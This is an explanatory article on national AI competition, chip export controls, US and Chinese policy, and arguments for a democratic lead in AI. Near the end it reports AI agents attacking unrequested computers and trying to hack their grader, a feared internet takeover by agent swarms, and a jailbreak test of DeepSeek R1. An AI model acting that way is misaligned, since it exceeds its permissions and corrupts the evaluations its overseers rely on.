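# National Competition in AI and the Alternatives: Winning the Race, Buying Foreign AI, and Dealing with Rival States' Systems

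## What the AI race is said to be, and where the idea came from

"The AI race" usually means the rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, over who builds the most capable artificial intelligence and whose AI products the rest of the world uses. Governments and AI companies cite it as a reason to build data centres quickly, restrict chip sales and regulate lightly. A country that expects a rival state to have powerful AI must decide whether to try to stay ahead, buy AI from someone else, or find ways to coexist with the rival's systems. Only a handful of governments could seriously attempt the first, while the other two options are open to almost every country.

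The race framing describes AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. It took hold in Washington after 2017, and its users have since changed their minds more than once about what the prize is. This is a large part of why people who agree there is a race can disagree so sharply about what to do.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year can be well behind it the next. Developers need compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres) to train a model, and more of it to run the model for users afterwards. Compute sits near the bottom of the AI stack, the layers an AI service depends on: chips, data centres, cloud services, models, and the applications people use. A country can be strong in one layer and depend on other countries for another. A hospital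 in Lisbon, for example, might write its own application but still rely on an American model running in an American cloud.

How a company releases a model determines how much control it keeps. Users of a closed model send their requests to the company's servers, and the company can refuse them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. It lets a follower gain some of a leader's skill without access to the leader's parameters. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, by the columnist Mike Elgan (2026), lists distillation as one of several ways American advances reach China, along with open models, hiring, academic collaboration, theft and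 proxy services that get around geographic blocks.

Export controls are legal limits on selling or giving access to chips, equipment or models to foreigners. They are most effective for physical goods, since a chip is much harder to copy than a file. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy or a military. It matters because a country can own the best model but be slow to use it, or use someone else's model very well.

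The most demanding term is decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defined it as an advantage sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing tend to use milder words for much the same thing, such as "robust military superiority". Mateusz argues that being much stronger than an opponent falls well short of Bostrom's definition. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but could not impose the political outcome it wanted.

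### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls, 2017–2022

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and lists a first-mover advantage among its aims. The council wanted China to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 some Chinese technologies were to lead the world and the core industry was to pass 400 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

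American readers remembered those passages, but competition with foreigners was one of several purposes the council had. The council also conceded that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It wrote at length about domestic problems: an ageing population, industrial upgrading, health care, and what it called social governance, which included sensing changes in public psychology early to keep society stable.

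American fears of losing an AI race date from that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon told readers of *The Atlantic*, in a sponsored article, that the United States faced a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Technology and defence companies took up the theme in their lobbying.

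The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported to Congress and the White House, turned the worry into policy recommendations. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired its 15 members, who included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The commission approved a 750-page report in March 2021 after two years of work, and warned that China had the means and the ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). Its recommendations included a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In their covering letter, the chair and vice chair told Americans to "embrace the AI competition", but said the country should race together with partners on projects that benefit everyone, such as discovering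 vaccines.

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, names Jason Matheny, one of the NSCAI commissioners, among the officials behind them. ChatGPT was released a month after the controls. Over the following two years some senior officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual work, might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. In their view, the chip controls were meant to keep China from reaching AGI first, a much larger aim than slowing a competitor in general.

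### From the essays of 2024 to the Action Plan

People had talked about an AI race for years without making clear whether they meant a race for world domination or ordinary economic competition. Mateusz says the idea of a race for domination became prominent in 2024, mainly because of two essays. In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should scale up AI quickly, limit rivals' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that backed the coalition. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

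DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. R1 performed competitively with a small fraction of the compute observers assumed its American rivals needed. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. On 27 January Nvidia, the American company whose chips DeepSeek had used, lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

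*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compared how officials and online publics in the United States and China talked about R1 in the months that followed. DeepSeek had trained the model on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed with reduced specifications so that it could be sold in China under the export controls. American officials treated this as a leak and a reason for more controls. Chinese state media told readers it meant the blockade had failed. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, engineers who cheered the model also pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software, a fact that fitted neither government's story.

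The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), also titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. In an epigraph, Trump describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarises the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and security. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Trump signed an order to promote exports of the American AI stack on the same day, according to the government's *AI Action Plan* website.

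The goal of the race had changed again, this time to AI dominance, which means that one country leads in models, computing power and worldwide adoption of its products. This does not require anyone to reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, then the administration's lead official on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. As Transformer observes, the case for cutting off China's chip supply weakens once AGI is no longer the goal. People have therefore used the idea of a race to argue both for withholding chips from China and for selling them to it.

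### The official language of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but called losing the country's edge over China a national security threat. Politicians in both parties use this language. Elgan quotes the Democratic senator Chris Coons, who tied American prosperity and safety to winning the race, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told an audience that month that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

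Less than two weeks after Trump's remarks in Ireland, the United States and China agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House had adopted Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets the American and Chinese announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the State Council kept the usual short form of "artificial intelligence".

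By 10 November, Bessent was calling for both competition and cooperation in the same speech. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted Americans to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". American officials still treat AI as a race, but they have added a hotline with China.

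### Three claims inside one word

People who speak of an AI race usually make three claims together, though each can be true without the others. They claim that states are competing, that the competition has a finish line, and that the winner's citizens will be better off.

There is plenty of evidence of competition. China's State Council declared it in 2017, American governments of both parties have acted on it, and the chip controls exist. Liu and Widder nevertheless argue that the race is "not a fact that the commentary describes". They say officials use talk of a race to authorise spending and restrictions, then point to the results as proof that the race is real. But a competition that began partly as a story can still be real. Their evidence concerns how people talked about a single model, so it explains how the rivalry reinforces itself better than it shows that there is none.

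It is much less clear that the race has a finish line, and American officials have contradicted one another about it. The Cipher Brief says that "practically speaking, races have a finish line," and gives Kennedy's promise of a moon landing as the model. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* rejected that comparison, saying the contest over AI was "not like the space race to the moon" because AI is not a single breakthrough. Four years later, the White House's Action Plan, as quoted in Asia Times, said that the United States and its allies had to win this race "just like we won the space race". If AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, there would be a finish line of a sort, since that state could stop the others from competing. A lead in worldwide adoption would not be final in the same way, because customers can switch and the leader has to win them again each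 year.

Even the decisive version needs more premises than its advocates usually state. Mateusz separates four:

- It is possible to build AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to get that advantage first.
- The United States can do it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying is still the best policy once rivals have reacted, whether by starting a project of their own or, at the extreme, by striking first.

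Advocates mostly argue for the last claim and take the other three for granted. The last is also easy to mistake for the weaker claim that racing would put a country ahead of China. A country can finish ahead and still be worse off than if nobody had raced, because an arms race can harm both sides while widening the gap between them.

Winning the AI race would not in itself determine whether a country's citizens benefit. *America's AI Action Plan* promises that victory will bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". A national lead could do that, but it could also enrich a few companies while residents near the data centres pay more for electricity. A country that never led might still do well by adopting what others had built.

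Five positions follow from different answers to these questions.

- National dominance: one's own country should lead in models, compute and worldwide adoption, and should treat that lead as a matter of national security.
- A lead held by democracies: a coalition of democratic states should reach the most powerful AI before authoritarian governments do, and use the lead to protect and spread democracy.
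- The objection to the race framing: describing AI as a race harms the citizens in whose name governments run it.
- Buying from abroad: a country that cannot match the United States or China should buy or download frontier AI and put its effort into using it well.
- Managing rival states' AI: governments should expect their rivals to have powerful AI and work on limiting the danger from it, instead of trying to outpace them.

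## The case for national AI dominance

Supporters of national dominance believe that leading in AI will make a country's citizens richer and safer, and that a country that falls behind may never recover. American politicians seldom argue the point at length because few of their colleagues dispute it. Donald Trump and Joe Biden rarely agreed, but both feared Chinese AI supremacy, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

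The argument, pieced together from its supporters' statements, has four premises: AI drives economic growth and military power; a lead in AI builds on itself; the leading country sets the standards and collects the income; and a country that depends on foreign AI is open to coercion. The first premise gives any country a reason to use AI, but showing that a country needs to lead requires the other three.

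### Growth and military power

The White House expects AI to bring "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once. It predicts new materials, drugs and ways of harnessing energy, new forms of education and media, and breakthroughs in science and mathematics. It tells American workers that AI will create well-paid jobs building the infrastructure, raise their standard of living, and complement their work instead of replacing it. It also concedes that the bottleneck today is slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of good models. Patients gain little from a national lead if their hospitals do not use the technology, so the White House wants Americans to adopt AI faster as well as build it.

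David Sacks made the military case on his podcast in mid-2025, saying that "the armies of the future are gonna be drones and robots" powered by AI. When the Action Plan came out that July, he said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). If he is right, a country cannot make up for inferior AI by spending more on soldiers.

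Leading also gives a country early warning. The White House reasons that because American models are ahead, their dangers show what adversaries will soon be capable of, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. In May 2026, after Anthropic had developed a model called Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch their vulnerabilities and planned to do the same with smaller ones, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A country further behind might learn of such weaknesses from an attacker. This is one of the better arguments for leading, partly because a head start of a few months would be enough.

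### Leads that compound

In September 2026 Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Bessent had told an audience in April that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. In cars or telephones, a country can fall behind for a decade and then recover. These remarks make sense only if AI is different because a lead in it helps the leader get further ahead.

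The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, explained why a lead in AI might be hard to reverse. He was writing five days after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, and he took the argument from Chris Brose, president of the defence firm Anduril. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have closed the gap by speeding up production. AI is different because developers use each generation to build the next. If China had better models, it would also improve them faster, and Americans would be trying to catch up with inferior tools. Brose said a country in that position might find it "impossible for you to ever catch up". Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but that does not make his reasoning wrong.

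Whether a country that starts late falls further behind depends on whether the gap is measured in time or in capability. Suppose two countries improve by the same rule, each at a speed set by how good its AI already is, and one starts eight months after the other. The follower repeats the leader's path and stays eight months behind, but the gap in capability grows if progress speeds up. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is four times as capable as the follower. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two months, the same eight-month lead makes it sixteen times as capable.

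The gap in months widens only if the leader gains some further advantage, such as more chips or a way to hold the follower back, and it narrows only if the follower finds a shortcut, such as copying. This is why people who accept the compounding argument care so much about chip sales and distillation.

The strongest version of the argument is a comparison of two mistakes. If Americans race and AI turns out to improve slowly, they will have wasted a lot of money, but they can stop. If they pause and AI turns out to improve itself, they will never be able to make up for the delay. Someone who is unsure how AI will improve therefore has a reason to race.

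This comparison is weak because it includes only one irreversible mistake. People who want to slow down fear another, building a system that nobody can control, and by the same logic a small chance of that would be a reason for caution. Brose accepts that developers should be "as careful about it as humanly possible", but he thinks slowing down is too risky. He and his opponents mainly disagree about how careful developers can be at full speed.

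### Standards, income and dependence

Bessent doubted that China would be discussing AI safety with the United States if China were ahead. Since it was not, he expected the Americans to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world. On this view, a leader shapes the rules because everyone else needs its cooperation. The White House worries about China shaping them instead, and complains that Chinese companies have tried to influence international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also sees open-weight models as a way to set standards without negotiation. If researchers and businesses everywhere build on a free model, that model can become the standard, so the White House wants the leading open-weight models to be American.

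Ron Wright, co-founder of an AI business coalition, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that American companies need the income from worldwide sales to finance research and new factories. He adds that customers are hard to win back. Once developers have built their tools around a supplier's system and governments have written their purchasing rules to fit it, a better product may not be enough to make them switch. If so, a commercial lead also compounds, even if AI doesn't improve itself, though more slowly than the lead Brose describes.

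The last premise is that leading in AI gives a country power over others. The Miami Herald says that the leading country gains influence over the systems that run logistics, finance, defence, energy, health care and communications. A government that could switch off or degrade those systems abroad could put pressure on other countries without going to war. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, makes the strongest claim, that Chinese AI dominance would end American sovereignty, "and we won't get it back in our lifetimes".

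American policy is good evidence that governments use this kind of power. The United States denies China its best chips, and the White House wants allies to adopt the same controls. To press allies that sell China what American firms may not, it proposes secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreigners make with American technology. An American can reasonably conclude that it is better to be the supplier than the customer. But the same evidence gives everyone else a reason to be wary of American dominance, and it does not show that leading is the only protection, since a country with several suppliers is also hard to coerce.

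### Selling or withholding

People who accept all four premises still disagree about whether to sell AI chips to China, because they define winning differently.

For Sacks, winning means the world runs on American technology. In May 2025 he justified exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as necessary "to win the AI race", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Nvidia, which makes the chips, also favours selling. Wright applies the same reasoning to China. After the 2022 export controls, he says, Chinese firms hurried to build their own chips, and Chinese developers learned to get good results from less computing power. By 2025 Chinese organisations had released more than 1,500 large language models, roughly 40% of the world's total, and Chinese cloud companies were selling cheap bundles of hardware, cloud services and software abroad. By this reasoning,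 each sale that Washington forbids gives a customer to Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips. Wright would still withhold the most sensitive technology but sell China chips that are a generation or two old.

Others think winning means having the strongest systems first. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, predicts that whoever runs the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century. He calls compute the most important input, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. On that view, the seller's profit is irrelevant because chips sold to China help train rival models.

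Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, rejected the commercial definition on 3 December 2026, when he opened a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said the race "is not simply about market share" and that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed with him about the chips but also wants to rein in AI development at home, which shows that someone can favour withholding chips without favouring a race.

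Much of the dispute depends on how soon people expect self-improving AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. Someone who expects self-improving AI within two or three years should accept that tradeoff, since a stronger Huawei in the 2030s would come too late to matter, but there is much more reason to reject it if ordinary competition will last for decades.

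### How chip policy has moved

The Action Plan avoided the choice by proposing that the United States sell its full AI stack "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and deny advanced compute to adversaries. The White House proposed using location-verification features in the chips to check where they had gone.

In December 2025 Trump also announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following month the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The offer excluded Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. This is close to the policy Wright recommends.

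In November 2026 the administration tightened its policy again because Chinese companies can rent time on American chips in data centres outside China, such as in Malaysia, and train models there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply overseas data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule exempts recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies.

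The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the United States to promoting worldwide adoption of American technology while keeping sensitive technology from being exploited. It credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

Selling only to some buyers works only if the seller knows where the chips end up. For years, Huang had said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. When House members questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, he mostly answered that he did not recall or did not know, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). This is a problem for anyone who relies on companies to vet their own customers, though it does not refute the economic case for selling abroad.

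### The American AI Exports Program

The administration's main tool for spreading the American stack is the American AI Exports Program, which is based on an executive order that Trump signed the day the Action Plan came out. The order is meant to advance American leadership and reduce other countries' reliance on adversaries' AI, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

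Companies apply as a consortium with a package that covers hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security, and applications for particular uses, so a foreign ministry could buy a working system without assembling one. The consortium names its target markets, lists the federal help it wants and explains how the package serves American interests. Commerce officials consult other departments, and the Commerce Secretary decides. American officials then promote the chosen packages abroad, help arrange federal finance and give priority to any export licences they need. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) set out most of these terms in April.

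Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers as a menu, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

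Designation does not guarantee a sale, and the programme may end up helping companies do what they would have done anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned of this in June and urged the administration to treat the scheme as economic statecraft. The first designations do little to ease this concern. Salesforce, the business software company that leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Support for single deals could make the problem worse, since companies are most likely to find those on their own.

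A week after naming the consortia, Commerce announced a much more concrete sale through a separate agreement with the government of Qatar. It will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The agreement sets rules on physical and remote access and on customer checks. American firms would control most of the computing power that the deal brings to Qatar, which suits a government that wants to sell chips abroad and keep control of them.

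### China's case for self-reliance

Chinese leaders have responded to the risk of depending on foreign technology by pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. In 2017, the State Council admitted that China lagged in high-end chips. The first Trump administration then stopped Huawei from having its chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Biden administration added controls in 2022 and 2023. China had tried for decades to build a chip industry, but Chan says these measures made self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain a priority. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls, particularly in semiconductors.

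The policy has changed what Chinese companies buy. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it, and Huawei accounted for about half of those sales. Chinese factories still struggle to make the best chips in large numbers, because they lack the most advanced machines and their older equipment produces more defective chips.

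Chinese policy combines self-reliance, which is defensive, with a national programme called AI Plus (AI+), which aims to use AI in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that benefits many industries, rather than AGI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes three parts to the approach: investment in core industries, reliable open-source platforms, and deep integration of AI across the economy. The theory is that models built for particular commercial needs will pay off sooner than frontier models, and that low prices will win customers in developing countries.

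Self-reliance is a less demanding aim than dominance, since two countries can both be self-reliant but cannot both dominate. American officials expect China to aim beyond self-reliance. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, a 2026 threat assessment describes China's national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

China's policy is also a problem for Americans who want to sell chips to China. They hope that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's chips will have less reason to build their own. But Chinese leaders have seen Washington cut off the supply, loosen the rules and tighten them again within four years. Even if China could buy American chips freely, its leaders would have good reason to keep funding an alternative.

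## The case for a lead held by democracies

People who want democracies to lead in AI care less about which country profits from it than about which governments can use it to control people. They expect AI to become powerful enough to keep a dictator in office indefinitely, or to let one state subdue the others, and they want governments that answer to voters to have it first. They support many of the same policies as advocates of national dominance, above all export controls on chips. Unlike those advocates, they could not call it winning if the United States led the world in AI and its government used the technology to crush opposition at home.

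### The entente strategy

This position developed in the two 2024 essays that made the idea of a race for domination prominent. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a dictator with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could use obedient machines to replace soldiers and police who might disobey. He also thought a lead of a year or two would make AI safer because it would give American labs time to stop and fix problems, which a lead of a month or two would not.

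Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies would use its lead in AI to become militarily superior and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off taking the offer than competing. Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough to start this process.

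Advocates of national dominance mostly want other countries as customers, but the entente needs them as allies, so the leading countries have to give them something.

### Repression without enforcers

Amodei described the danger more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel most people are willing to be. An autocrat with powerful AI would not face those limits. Armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, and AI companions that people had used for years could persuade them to be loyal. Amodei adds that AI could advise a ruler on strategy, as a "virtual Bismarck".

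He ranks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the greatest threat because it combines advanced AI with autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next, ahead of autocracies that only host large data centres. He also lists AI companies, and admits that this is awkward because he runs one. He worries about democracies because AI tools need so few operators that a government might be able to attack a crowd even if its army would refuse to fire.

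He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he supports new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment. For drone armies, he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. A country does not gain these safeguards by leading in AI, and it could easily take the lead years before it passed the laws.

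Amodei also considers two reasons a lead might be unnecessary. A country with nuclear weapons might deter an AI-powered attack, but he fears that AI could find its submarines, or that conquest through propaganda would never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. Countries could also build defences against drones and cyberattacks, but he thinks they would need AI about as good as the attacker's. Since each generation of AI helps to build the next, he wants to keep autocracies from entering that loop first.

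A democratic lead would protect people in other countries from conquest more directly than it would protect people in China from their own government. Amodei concedes that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own population. An autocrat could do that with any AI good enough to watch people who have no AI of their own. To help people in China, the coalition would have to keep China below some level of capability or use its lead to pressure the government, besides staying ahead.

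*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection. It calls Amodei's reasoning strange because he himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. A government can be brutal at home without planning to conquer anyone. Amodei's best reply is that he worries about what a government could do with an overwhelming advantage, whatever it intends now. But that worry applies to every government, so his safeguards for democracies are as important as the lead.

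### Anthropic's route to a longer lead

Amodei's company, Anthropic, published a plan based on these fears in its policy paper *2028* on 14 May 2026. The company argues that whoever builds the most advanced AI systems will shape the rules for using them, and that AI will end authoritarian governments' dependence on human enforcers. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to repress people on a scale that officials could not manage alone.

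In this argument, compute is the bottleneck for Chinese labs, which have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but not enough chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of production plans which found that Huawei would make only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter restrictions the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy work, had already told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant factor in China's progress that Americans could control.

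Better algorithms could in principle make up for a shortage of chips, but Anthropic argues that researchers need compute to find them, because they have to run experiments, and that compute will matter even more as AI models do more of the research. Anthropic also doubts that export controls have done much to speed up Chinese chipmaking, because China was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. Kyle Chan, by contrast, told Congress that the controls would speed it up over the medium and long term.

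Anthropic gives two explanations for why Chinese models were only several months behind American ones in May, despite the importance of chips. Chinese companies still use American chips, either by smuggling them in or by renting time in data centres in Southeast Asia, and they distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The company believes that if governments closed both routes, it might be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it does not derive this figure from its compute estimates. The size of any attainable lead depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

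Anthropic also claims that a longer lead would make AI safer. When companies are closely matched, they feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments are reluctant to regulate. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

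Those results are good evidence that some Chinese models are easier to misuse, but weaker evidence that a lead over China would make American companies careful, because those companies also race each other. An American lab that is two years ahead of every Chinese lab might be only two weeks ahead of another American lab.

### Two scenarios and three requests

In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American lab makes a breakthrough, China doesn't have something similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese companies sell theirs only to a few autocracies. More countries join the American side because it is ahead, which strengthens the lead. The United States uses its advantage to get cooperation from China on AI governance and trade.

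In the other scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind. China makes up for slightly worse AI by adopting it faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer markets, using older Chinese chips that China can spare because its own companies can get American ones.

Anthropic asks policymakers for three things:

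- Close the gaps in export controls, including smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
- Make clear in law that distillation by these methods is illegal, and help American labs share information about it with each other and the government.
- Promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers.

The Trump administration has since moved towards the first with its November rule on overseas data centres, and is already pursuing the third through its exports programme.

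Anthropic would benefit commercially from much of this. It sells access to closed models, so it gains if the law stops competitors from copying them and if American diplomats help find buyers abroad. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) notes that in September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks Amodei may well be sincere but objects to letting the industry police itself.

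The company's financial interest is a reason to check its figures, particularly its claims about distillation, where it is both the source of the evidence and the injured party. That interest does not settle the argument about chips, since Nvidia has an equally obvious interest in selling them.

### Slowing down without falling behind

Four months after the paper, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei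 feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

He does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm it, and he proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its training process and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
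2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

Until there is such an agreement, Amodei says, any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian states (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). A longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He therefore treats the lead as time that companies can spend on safety. He made the same argument in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, saying that with a two-year lead, American developers could spend six months on safety.

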